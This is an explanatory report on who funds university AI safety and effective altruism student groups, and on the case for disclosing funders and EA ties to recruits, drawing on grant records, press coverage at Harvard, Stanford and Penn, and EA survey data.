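# Disclosing funders and effective altruism ties in university AI safety and effective altruism groups

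## Who pays for student AI safety and effective altruism groups

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and argument to find and do what helps others most. Many universities have an EA student group, and many now also have an AI safety group, which teaches students about risks from advanced AI and helps members find work reducing them. Some, but not all, AI safety groups grew out of EA groups. A few philanthropic bodies supply much of the money for both kinds of group, in the hope that the students who join will go into particular careers. Some people in and around the movement therefore argue that a group should tell recruits who funds it, what ties it has to EA and what it is trying to achieve. No known written rule obliges a group to name its funders. Disclosure in this sense has to reach recruits while it can still affect their choice, so a line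 in a public grants database is not enough for a first-year student who comes to a meeting out of casual interest.

New members usually start with an introductory fellowship, a discussion course that lasts several weeks and may carry no stipend. EA Funds' *Mentorship and Funding* gives two examples of possible EA group projects: eight weeks of discussion groups or dinners to engage new students, and a two-night retreat for the 10 to 30 most engaged members. AI safety groups run similar courses, along with reading groups, talks and career advice. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) describes a funding programme for these groups that will pay for "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza". The programme's stated purpose is to prepare organisers and their members for careers in the field.

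### Why donors care about students

The case for funding these groups is that money is plentiful but suitable people are scarce, so it makes sense to spend money on finding people before they have settled on a career. In 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy opened a programme to support student organisers. Bergal and Zabel, the staff members who announced it, contrasted an "abundance of funding" with the limited number of people motivated to work on longtermist projects. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. In EA it goes together with work on extinction risks, including AI.

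Bergal and Zabel's evidence came from a survey of people already working on the projects that Open Philanthropy valued most. These respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they assigned to EA and related sources for putting them on their path. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that share, or about 4–5% of the total. The respondents were people the funder considered successes, and they were recalling their own histories, so the survey cannot show what they would have done had no group existed. Bergal and Zabel nonetheless thought good organisers were worth paying for. They thought raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it added five percentage points to the chance of a very strong group instead of a median one.

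The argument still applies in 2026, and the sums are now much larger. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars and a field with too few people to direct the money.

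### From the donors to the groups, 2022 to 2024

The funding originates with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna explained that the couple preferred to work with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate organization that would research causes and recommend grants to them and, eventually, to other donors. That organization became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

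From mid-2022, Open Philanthropy funded students mainly through the University Organizer Fellowship, which replaced an earlier programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports EA groups. The Fellowship covered group expenses and paid organisers for their time. According to the terms on Open Philanthropy's website at the time, undergraduates working part-time typically received the equivalent of $21–27 an hour in the United States, and other part-time organisers $25–32. Organisers generally received this pay as individual lump-sum grants, not as employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy. By the launch, Open Philanthropy had offered support to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly.

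Open Philanthropy (2024) put the Fellowship's grants for 2022–2024 at about $5,873,322 and listed more than a hundred places where it had supported groups, from Harvard and Oxford to Hanoi and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The groups could be about EA, longtermism, rationality or a specific cause. The entry gives one total and a list of places, so a student at Yale can learn that someone there received money, but not who, how much, or for which group.

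Some of the largest AI safety groups were funded by a separate route. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a grant of $1,170,000 in October 2024 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local AI safety organisation, to cover the operating costs of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment. It followed earlier support in December 2023. The grant equals about a fifth of what the Fellowship had listed for all its places over three years. Because the money went to the Initiative, the student groups were already one step removed from the funder.

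### The end of undergraduate stipends

Late in 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would pass the funding of EA groups back to CEA and stop paying undergraduates to organise groups of any kind. The handover to CEA was mostly administrative. Funding student groups well takes a lot of staff attention, and CEA knew the organisers better because it already mentored them and ran retreats for them. EA groups could apply to the Fellowship until 31 December 2024.

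Open Philanthropy said the decision about stipends was harder. It thought they had real value, but paying undergraduates for part-time organising was unusual among campus groups. In the announcement, it described the decision as "spending weirdness points wisely", meaning that an audience will tolerate only so much strangeness. Organisers already have to explain unconventional ideas about AI or charity, and Open Philanthropy did not want them to have to defend their own pay as well. It continued to pay for food, retreats and sometimes office space, where it judged that the benefits compared better with the drawbacks. In January 2025 it added that graduate organisers of non-EA groups could still receive stipends, reasoning that paying them is less unusual and that they give up more by spending time on organising.

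This was a change from 2022, when Bergal and Zabel foresaw that the spending might look frivolous and wrote that they would rather explain an unconventional choice than drop it for fear of criticism.

Readers of the announcement raised two objections. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation Lightcone, argued that giving up cost-effective grants in order to look frugal is itself wasteful, and that organisers would now find their support more complicated to explain. Another commenter replied that a group which recruits people to altruism may well do worse if its organisers draw unusually good pay, so the saving could be sound on the funder's own principles. The second objection was about fairness. Under the parallel post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), an organiser said a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had mattered most in making it possible to set up a group, and feared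 that organising would become a pursuit for students with money. CEA's staff accepted that such cases probably exist but did not know how many. The decision has a limited effect on disclosure, since it removed the fact that organisers found most awkward to explain but left the rest of the funding unchanged.

### The handover to Kairos

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups for about seven more months. On 22 July 2025 it closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy said that it likes to move small-grant programmes elsewhere when it can, that there had been no clear candidate before, and that organisers would benefit from more active support than it could give. It stressed at both handovers that its opinion of student groups had not changed.

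| New applications | EA groups apply to | AI safety groups apply to | Pay for part-time student organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to end of 2024 | Open Philanthropy; CEA for expenses | Open Philanthropy | Undergraduates and graduates |
| January to July 2025 | CEA | Open Philanthropy | Graduates, in non-EA groups |
| Since 22 July 2025 | CEA | Kairos | Some graduates, in AI safety groups |

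According to *Group Support Grants*, the Centre for Effective Altruism gives groups small grants, $400–1,500 a year by default, which they can't use to pay for anyone's time. Groups devoted to a single cause, such as AI safety, are not eligible, but an EA group may spend its grant on an AI safety fellowship. A student can therefore take an EA-funded course on AI risk without joining an AI safety group.

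Kairos funds groups through its Pathfinder programme. When the programme launched, Kairos promised each new group an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organisers draft with a mentor. The money covers meals, rooms and merchandise, and selected graduate organisers may get a stipend. Experienced organisers can apply for money without the mentoring. Kairos said funding would stay at about the level Open Philanthropy had provided. In the first half of 2025, expense requests to Open Philanthropy were commonly for $2,000 to $10,000 a year.

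Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. Besides student groups, that money has to cover research training, workshops and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos plans to start new student groups at top universities and to pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups. It is also piloting a database for organisations in the field to share information about programme participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos counts around 80 people who have taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, but says it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway.

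### Why "who funds you?" has several answers

Kairos is an intermediary funder, which means it passes on money from another donor. Student groups often receive this money through a second intermediary, because a group that isn't a legal entity cannot easily hold money. Kairos arranged for a charity, BERI, to act as fiscal sponsor, which means it handles the money on the group's behalf. The organisers get a card with a spending limit. When one of them buys dinner for a reading group, the payment goes through BERI, from a budget that Kairos approved. Kairos gets its money largely from Coefficient Giving, and most of what Coefficient Giving has given to date came from Moskovitz and Tuna. A recruit who asks who paid for dinner could truthfully be told any of these names, but BERI and Kairos would mean little to a newcomer.

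The same is true on the EA side, where Open Philanthropy has funded CEA for many years. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists a £240,000 grant in September 2024 for the CEA team that supports groups, though the formal recipient was another body, the Effective Ventures Foundation. The two handovers therefore changed the named funder of a group's grant much more than the source of the money.

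An intermediary can pass on a funder's influence as well as its money. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans", so the larger funder has a say in what student groups are offered, although it no longer deals with most of them.

The original source of the money is also becoming harder to identify. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures. As of March 2026, the organisation was describing its fundraising from other donors mainly in terms of global health. This suggests that student groups' money still comes largely from the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune, though the public figures are not enough to confirm it.

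### How far the donors' wealth depends on AI companies

Most of the money so far has come from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) attributes most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by then to the couple. The next wave of donations may come from people who made their money in AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

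Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The article relies on a forecast of roughly $40 billion a year in new philanthropy, which it attributes to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Berger, speaking to Smith, was drawing on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff had estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and spending a tenth of that each year gives the figure. The forecast covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare, and measures what donors intend to give. This evidence doesn't establish Stan's conclusion for the funding of student groups today, but the conclusion is plausible as a forecast because people made rich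 by Anthropic are likely to give some of their money to Coefficient Giving.

There are personal ties as well. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing it money in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

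Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. The *New York Times* quotes him as saying that the couple invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (excerpted at length in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Those statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that he funds AI safety work to protect the company. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from its sale, but the nonprofit's wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, so a student group cannot find out whether any of its own money will come from there.

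## What reporters found at Harvard, Stanford and Penn

Journalists examined student groups at Harvard and Stanford in 2023 and at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 2026. In each case, a determined reader could already have learned a good deal about the groups' money or aims from Open Philanthropy's website or the EA Forum, where people in the movement post and debate plans. Recruits were more likely to rely on what organisers told them and how organisers answered questions.

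### Harvard, March 2023

The fullest account is Scott and Wall-Feng's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, published in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson. It describes the undergraduate EA group and the Harvard AI Safety Team, which two students founded in 2022. The AI Safety Team was not an EA organisation, but it took money from EA funders and many members of the EA group worked with it.

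Some of that money was on the public record. Open Philanthropy listed a $75,000 grant to a named student for organising the EA community at Harvard, and $250,000 to CEA to rent and refurbish a temporary office for the AI Safety Team for one year. Each entry is two sentences long and gives the purpose only in general terms.

The reporters asked the EA group's president how it used its grants. He replied that this was not his area of expertise, paused for 15 seconds and added that "sometimes we get funding for club activities". He was open about the funder, telling them that Open Philanthropy "cares about making the world better". But a recruit who got the same answers would not have learned how much money there was, what it bought or why a foundation wanted to spend it on students.

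One of the AI Safety Team's founders, who held a University Organizer Fellowship from the autumn of 2022, told the reporters that he didn't know whether he was allowed to disclose the amount. This suggests that nobody had made the rules clear to him. He thought of the money as an hourly wage, because he had given up other jobs to build the group. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3.1 million for 116 people in that round, an average of about $26,700 each, but that average doesn't show what any one organiser received.

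The other founder, the student named in the $75,000 grant from February 2022, gave the most exact answer. She wrote that she no longer organised for the EA group and had spent about $14,000 of the grant on the AI Safety Team, with Open Philanthropy's approval. Of that, $7,200 went on software and most of the rest on lodging at a workshop in Virginia with MIT's AI safety group. Nearly a fifth of a grant for EA organising had therefore gone to a group that did not call itself EA. This was not improper, since the funder had agreed to it, but anyone who relied on the public entry would have been misled about where the money went.

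In 2022 organisers used part of an Open Philanthropy grant to take students from the EA group's introductory course on a weekend retreat at Essex Woods, a venue north of Boston that charges about $5,000 a night. Afterwards they used a feedback form to ask attendees how uncomfortable the spending had made them feel. Scott and Wall-Feng don't report whether anyone had told the students who was paying. The co-president of the university-wide EA group defended such spending with the donors' argument that people are scarcer than money, and compared it to what companies spend on recruitment.

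The group's aims were also easier to learn from its organisers than from its course, which could have left a first-year student with a mistaken idea of what most members did next. The seven-week course, called the Arete Fellowship, covered five main topics, including global health and animal welfare. The reporters sat in on the global health session, where students discussed which of four charities they would give to. Yet a board member recalled that the group had no major project in global health when they joined and "was only focused on longtermism and AI". The president guessed that more members worked on AI than on any other problem, though he said the group tried not to favour any problem unfairly. The group did later support global health projects that the board member ran.

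One of the course's leaders told the reporters that the group mainly tried to get "high-potential individuals" into careers on the problems it cared about. The president had also been open about recruiting, and in December 2021 he posted a sample recruiting conversation on the EA Forum. In it, the organiser says he is choosing his degree for the good it will let him do and, if the other student stays interested, suggests an introductory fellowship or a reading group. The student might have taken this for small talk and not realised, as Forum readers could, that it was a recruiting method.

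#### The name of the office

CEA also planned a much larger office in Harvard Square, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 over five years. It was to hold about 50 people from EA-affiliated organisations and related projects. Ahmid and Michel (2022), who were planning the office, wrote in the EA Forum post *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office at Harvard Square?* that one section would be for student outreach.

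Three months later Kaleem (2022), in *What should we call the Harvard EA office?*, asked forum users for suggestions. One proposed the "Harvard Square Effective Altruism Space", which would be easy to find. The co-president of the university-wide group didn't want "EA" in the name, partly because, he said, it would invite "hypocrisy charges" over a nice central office for people who were "ostensibly being altruistic". He thought people making such charges would not have considered how much good offices help productivity.

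The Crimson quoted most of this comment but left out the words "among other reasons", which makes the worry about hypocrisy look like his only motive. The episode is also less striking given that similar offices elsewhere had names like Constellation and Lightcone, and another commenter pointed out that offices aren't meant to face the public much. Even so, a student walking into "Apollo", the name the co-president liked best, would have had less idea whose building it was.

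Public sources left it unclear whether the office would ever open. The co-president told the Crimson that Open Philanthropy had put the grant under review after CEA signed the lease, and that CEA was trying to sublet the space. Yet Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023) records another $7,644,020 for a Harvard Square office in April 2023, just after the article came out, and describes the office as an ongoing project.

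Reporters do not always ask about funding either. Eight days before the long feature, the Crimson ran Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, a news profile of the same AI group. The article covered the group's concern with AI risk, its 35 members, its research and its reading groups, but did not mention EA or any funder.

### Stanford, July 2023

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku wrote about AI safety groups at American universities for the Washington Post (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News). Tiku's main example was Stanford AI Alignment, which Gabriel Mukobi had helped to organise in the summer of 2022. That September, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists to advertise the group's for-credit seminar on AI safety. He wrote that AI with human values might end disease and poverty, and that failure could lead to extinction. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came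 to a half-hour introduction, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

By then Mukobi had published a long plan for the group on the EA Forum, in which he explained how it began. In the spring of 2022 the organisers of Stanford's EA group had decided to split off a separate AI group to reach suitable students "without the direct EA association". They had noticed that emails about AI speakers brought in people they had never met, some of whom had heard of the EA course and chosen not to apply. Mukobi reasoned that people don't need an EA outlook to work on AI risk, and that parts of EA might put good candidates off.

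Another reason for the split was that some members had complained that Stanford EA at times seemed to be only about AI. A separate AI group would let the EA group go back to comparing causes, and students who joined the AI group would know which problem it worked on. But the split also made the connection between the two groups harder to see.

Mukobi's plan had four stages:

1. Organisers would invite a very wide range of students to an introductory session with free food and books, early in the term, before their timetables filled up.
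2. Those who signed up would join a reading group, which would also test how well they suited the field.
3. Students who stayed interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly work sessions and invitation-only events.
4. They would move into jobs in the field and, ideally, come back to help the next students.

Mukobi called the second stage a "funnel" and the third a "pipeline". His main measure of success was the number of students who took up careers in AI alignment and would not have done so without the group. (AI alignment is work on making AI systems act on human values; Mukobi also used the term for other work on extinction risk from AI.) He also sketched how a student might experience the process: an information session with free food, then an interesting reading group, then a friendly community, then surprise at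 being thought ready for a job. The student learns about the career goal gradually, though the organisers have it in mind from the first invitation. Mukobi mentioned the field's need for talented people in his draft invitation, so he didn't intend to keep the goal secret, but he gave no hint there of the selection that would follow.

Mukobi listed food, books, travel for guests and pay for organisers as costs, and thought the total would be well within the range of a normal grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports such projects. He also hoped to place the group under one of two Stanford centres, partly to benefit from their reputation. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to launch one of them, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

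Tiku quoted Mukobi's phrase "reputational hazards" and counted the AI safety movement's association with EA among them, but Mukobi had used the phrase for the risks of building a public group among people who thought AI alignment was not worth working on. Because of this worry, he planned to avoid approaching sceptical AI professors, except to ask for a few minutes at the start of a class. Tiku did not quote the passage about reaching students without the EA association, which is better evidence that the group wanted distance from EA.

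A plan is also weak evidence of what a group did. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the group had "diverged significantly" from parts of the plan. The September email fits the plan, but it was only an advertisement, and Tiku does not report what students heard about EA at the introduction or in a reading group. The AI group's connection to EA is still easy to find on the EA Forum, where Stanford Effective Altruism says it sometimes works with the group. Stanford AI Alignment's own page there lists moving students into AI safety careers first in its mission.

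### The argument over the Post's figures

Tiku also wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing people to work against rogue AI. Its new fellowship could pay undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

Aaron Gertler, an Open Philanthropy employee, replied on the EA Forum the day after Lizka (2023) opened a discussion there with *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He accepted the half-billion figure for the organisation's total AI spending over eight years, if EA and extinction-risk work counted as partly about AI. But he said less than 5% of it, which would be under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was a prorated maximum, he wrote, which a student might get for taking a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city. Most organisers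 received far less.

Gertler added that nearly all groups had budgets much smaller than $100,000, and gave one American organiser's budget as typical:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services such as Zoom | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$7,500** |

That total is within the usual range of expense requests in early 2025, but it leaves out any pay for organisers, and the funder picked the example. Some groups had access to much more. The Harvard grant for EA organising was ten times as large, and one night at Essex Woods cost more than this group's retreat for the year.

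Gertler's correction is persuasive about the amounts of money. Tiku's figures were not false, but they could easily have led a reader to think that student clubs had received half a billion dollars and that their leaders usually earned a professional salary. A group could have prevented that misunderstanding among its recruits by telling them its budget.

Forum users disagreed about whether the article was fair. Nathan Young called it "within tolerance" and fairly supportive in tone. Jeff Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to get the facts right but had chosen unsympathetic words, such as "enthralled", and had brought in a largely irrelevant old scandal about the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought the article was mostly meant to stir up controversy. Neither they nor Gertler discussed the recruiting email, so nobody in the discussion challenged Tiku's account of it or defended what Mukobi had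 left out.

### Penn, April 2026

The Penn case is different because the club was open about EA from the beginning. In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reported on the first general meeting of EA@Penn, a revived student club. Its president told the students that EA tries to do the most good for the most people, and compared the cost of training a guide dog with the cost of eye surgery in Africa. Earlier organisers had also named EA in their entry for new students in the University of Pennsylvania's *Trying to solve the world’s most pressing problems* (2024), where they listed causes from pandemics to factory farming.

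The president told the magazine that the EA justification for running the club was "multiplying your impact". He could work on AI safety or give away a tenth of his income, he said, but he could also persuade others to do the same. He hoped the club would be fun too. When he had asked on the EA Forum for co-organisers, one person replied that the club would be a "force multiplier" that produced "value-aligned, high-agency kids" for the movement.

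In the magazine's account of the meeting, though, the president talks about helping people effectively, not about changing the careers of those in the room. Nobody mentions who paid for the pizza either. The reporters may simply have left this out, and a club can buy a few pizzas without a foundation's support. Open Philanthropy had listed Penn among the places where it supported groups, but that does not establish who funds the revived club.

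The magazine also spoke to a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, who had left because the role made her feel "instrumental". CEA had given her club "a bunch of grant money" and introduced her to mentors she found too eager to make converts. Officially, the club only introduced students to ideas, but she found it hard to do that without implying that they should base their careers on them. She still found EA intellectually interesting.

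The organiser's complaint is more about aims than money. She knew who funded the club but was still uncomfortable serving someone else's recruiting goal. A new member who had only the official description would have found it harder than she did to work out what the club was for. However, she is one person recalling her own experience, and the article includes no reply from CEA to what she said.

### Reports from other campuses

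Reporters did not choose Harvard, Stanford and Penn at random from the many places where Open Philanthropy supported groups. All three are famous universities, and there were large grants to write about at Harvard and Stanford. The articles are good evidence that particular organisers gave vague answers or left EA out of particular messages, because the reporters quote the organisers and in several cases the original posts are still online. The articles cannot show how common this is, which would require collecting recruiting emails and first-meeting slides from groups picked without regard to their fame or funding.

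Other student newspapers mostly found less to remark on. In April 2023, The Middlebury Campus' *It's time to change the world* profiled a club that met weekly to discuss how to do good with limited resources. The same month, Peeler's *Effective Altruism club aims to do good* introduced Northwestern's club through a co-president who had become interested in the ideas as a first-year student. Both clubs had effective altruism in their names, so students could see the tie to the movement before attending. A name like Stanford AI Alignment doesn't show such a tie, so an AI safety group's emails and first meetings matter more.

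Student journalists began writing about the EA movement's money after FTX, the cryptocurrency company of the major EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. That month, The Gazelle (2022), the student newspaper at NYU Abu Dhabi, wrote that his fall had tainted EA, at a time when the university's own EA group had been growing quickly. The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024), by a Yale student, describes a discussion of criticism of EA at the last session of an introductory fellowship, a few weeks after the collapse.

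Some recruiting starts before university. In October 2024 the front page of Cherwell (2024), an Oxford student newspaper, advertised a first-person feature about EA's efforts to recruit future Oxford and Cambridge students, including the writer. 34th Street interviewed a Penn student who had attended the Atlas Fellowship in the summer before his last year of school. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund funded the programme, which flew teenagers to Berkeley for 12 days and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. In one class, AI alignment researchers talked about their work, which convinced him that the problem was serious. He now researches AI safety at Penn.

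## The case for telling recruits, and the objections

The arguments for disclosure start from the difference in stakes between trying a reading group and acting on it. Trying one takes an evening, but a student who changes degree or career because of it gives up far more, and the funders and many organisers hope for career changes.

### Informed choice

The simplest argument has three premises and a conclusion:

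1. AI safety and EA groups invite students to consider changing their careers.
2. Anyone who advises another person on so large a decision should mention whatever could reasonably change how that person weighs the advice.
3. The group's funder, its ties to EA and its hopes for its members could all do so.
4. The group should therefore tell recruits these things before they decide.

The best reply is to dispute the third premise. An argument about AI risk is equally sound whoever funds the group presenting it, and when a student changes career, the donors mainly gain progress on a problem that they think threatens everyone. This reply works well for students who can judge the arguments themselves, but a first-year student cannot check much of a technical field in eight weeks. They have to rely on the organisers' choice of readings and speakers, so it matters what the organisers want.

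*Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* (2025), a post by an organiser of EA Bath, a British student group, describes how a recruit can be misled without hearing anything false. A member interested in conservation and plant biology went to an EA student conference in London, where about half the organisations worked on AI, and came back wondering whether EA had much to offer her. The organiser usually mentioned climate change and pandemics before AI at recruiting stalls, and explained how EA compares causes but not how unevenly it funds them. The post calls this sort of silence "deception by omission".

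One commenter replied that anyone who looks to EA for jobs has misunderstood it, because EA is a set of ideas about giving and most members will never receive money from an EA organisation. Another answered that moving talented people into jobs is a main aim of the organisations that support EA groups. Joining takes time, so people who care about conservation or education should learn early which opportunities are closed to them. Funders and organisers measure success largely by counting careers, which fits the second commenter's view better.

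The informed-choice argument doesn't require a full account in a two-minute pitch. According to the EA Bath post, the important moments come later, in follow-up conversations, the introductory fellowship and the first few meetings, when people decide whether to get seriously involved.

### The charge of a hidden agenda

Some critics think that what the Bath organiser saw as an omission is a strategy. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that EA's leaders have long described the movement differently to the public than to committed members. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed the EA community online for four years without taking part. The study draws on 4,836 texts from a collection of more than 12,000, including 1,197 from three forums. Gleiberman also used web archives to recover deleted pages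 and traced grants between organisations. Gleiberman did not interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

According to Gleiberman, the same words mean different things to newcomers and committed members. To a newcomer, "impartiality" means that a child in a distant country matters as much as one nearby, which is a reason to buy malaria nets. To committed members, it mainly means that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, which is a reason to work on AI. Because the vocabulary stays the same, a recruit can move from the first view to the second in small steps.

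Some of the quotations are damaging. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, discussed a new careers organisation on a utilitarian forum. The leader advised it to talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

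Gleiberman accepts that people in EA sincerely believe they are doing good, and describes the AI agenda as "hidden in plain sight" because EA organisations wrote about it openly for years. This difference between publishing a fact and disclosing it is the part of the study that matters most for student groups.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, accusing EA's founders of planning "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Her evidence, largely Gleiberman's doctoral research and many of the same forum posts, shows that several influential people recommended discretion about AI, but it doesn't establish a plan. Both authors also quote people who objected. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to an AI research institute were writing introductions to EA about global poverty. A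 2019 guide for organisers warned that mentioning only the less controversial causes could mislead people. The harshest quotation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in 2013 valued the rest of EA mainly for drawing people towards "the actual plot". He is not one of the four CEA founders Weiss-Blatt names.

Neither author measured what newcomers heard. Gleiberman prioritised posts by leaders and posts about outreach, which works well for finding strategy but not for learning what a typical organiser said at a typical first meeting. The most damaging remarks date from 2011 to 2015, well before Open Philanthropy's student programme. They concern introductions to EA that began with poverty, so they bear less on AI safety groups, which name their cause openly.

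### What surveys can show

The Bath organiser supports the complaint with figures on how priorities differ between more and less engaged members. The organiser attributes these figures to the 2024 EA Survey, but they come from the 2022 survey, which Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey*. About 3,000 people rated how far EA should prioritise each cause, from no resources to top priority. Elsey and Moss counted AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk as longtermist, global poverty and mental health as "neartermist", and animal welfare and climate change as neither. They then looked at which kind of cause each person rated highest.

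The 2024 survey, which Pedersen and Moss describe in *EA Survey 2024*, had about 1,850 respondents and used a different measure. It asked people to divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes.

| Survey and measure | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: highest rating to longtermist causes only | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: highest rating to neartermist causes only | 13% | 31% |
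| 2024: average share of resources for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: average share for near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Pedersen and Moss warn against treating the new measure as a replacement for the old one, so the table cannot show a trend. Both surveys show a gap in the same direction, but the 2024 figures give a milder picture than the Bath post. Highly engaged respondents would still spend nearly 30% on helping people in the near term. Even in 2022, about 40% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating to both kinds of cause or to neither.

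The Bath organiser infers that people shift towards longtermism as they become more involved. A single survey cannot show this, because it compares different people at one moment. If 100 newcomers answered as the less engaged did in 2022, 26 would favour only longtermist causes, 31 would favour only neartermist ones, and 43 would fall into neither camp. If all of them then became highly engaged, and 18 of the 31 and three of the 43 were persuaded to favour only longtermist causes, the group would divide 47, 13 and 40, exactly as the highly engaged did.

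Suppose instead that nobody changes their mind. Half of the 26 longtermists become highly engaged, but only one in eight of the 31 neartermists and one in four of the other 43 do. The highly engaged are then 47% longtermist and 14% neartermist, which is almost the same result. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including those who leave, to tell whether people are changing their views or whether those with certain views are more likely to stay.

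Some evidence supports each explanation. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. So some members do change their minds, but people who had left EA were unlikely to take the survey.

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group gives an example of selection. In the last week of an introductory fellowship, he asked the participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He steered the two who chose AI safety towards conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the others. A group run like this would become keener on AI even if no member changed their mind. He suspects that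 he overestimates the role of persuasion, and that most highly engaged members arrived with a worldview close to EA's.

Under either explanation, a newcomer has reason to want the figures. If persuasion is strong, their views may change. If selection is strong, a newcomer who cares most about poverty may well leave.

Several commenters on the EA Bath post rejected its claim that EA pretends to be more "cause-neutral" than it is. They said cause neutrality means being open to any cause and then ranking causes by their scale, how much others neglect them and how much progress is possible. It never meant equal funding, and someone who ranks causes honestly will end up favouring a few. This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it is less helpful in the case of the plant biologist, who could easily have taken "open to any cause" to mean there would be room for hers. The commenter who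 set out the definition agreed that it would be wrong to let people think EA treats all causes equally.

Another commenter doubted the post's claim that most EA funding goes to AI and other longtermist causes, because GiveWell still directs the largest sum each year. An organiser repeating the post's wording might therefore mislead recruits by overstating the share that goes to those causes.

### Trust

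Another argument for telling recruits is that those who stay will probably learn about the funders and the ties to EA anyway, from an article or a friend. If they learn late, they may look back on the group's earlier kindness as a recruiting technique, which they would have no reason to do if they had known from the start. A group that wants to keep its members' trust should therefore tell them before they hear it elsewhere.

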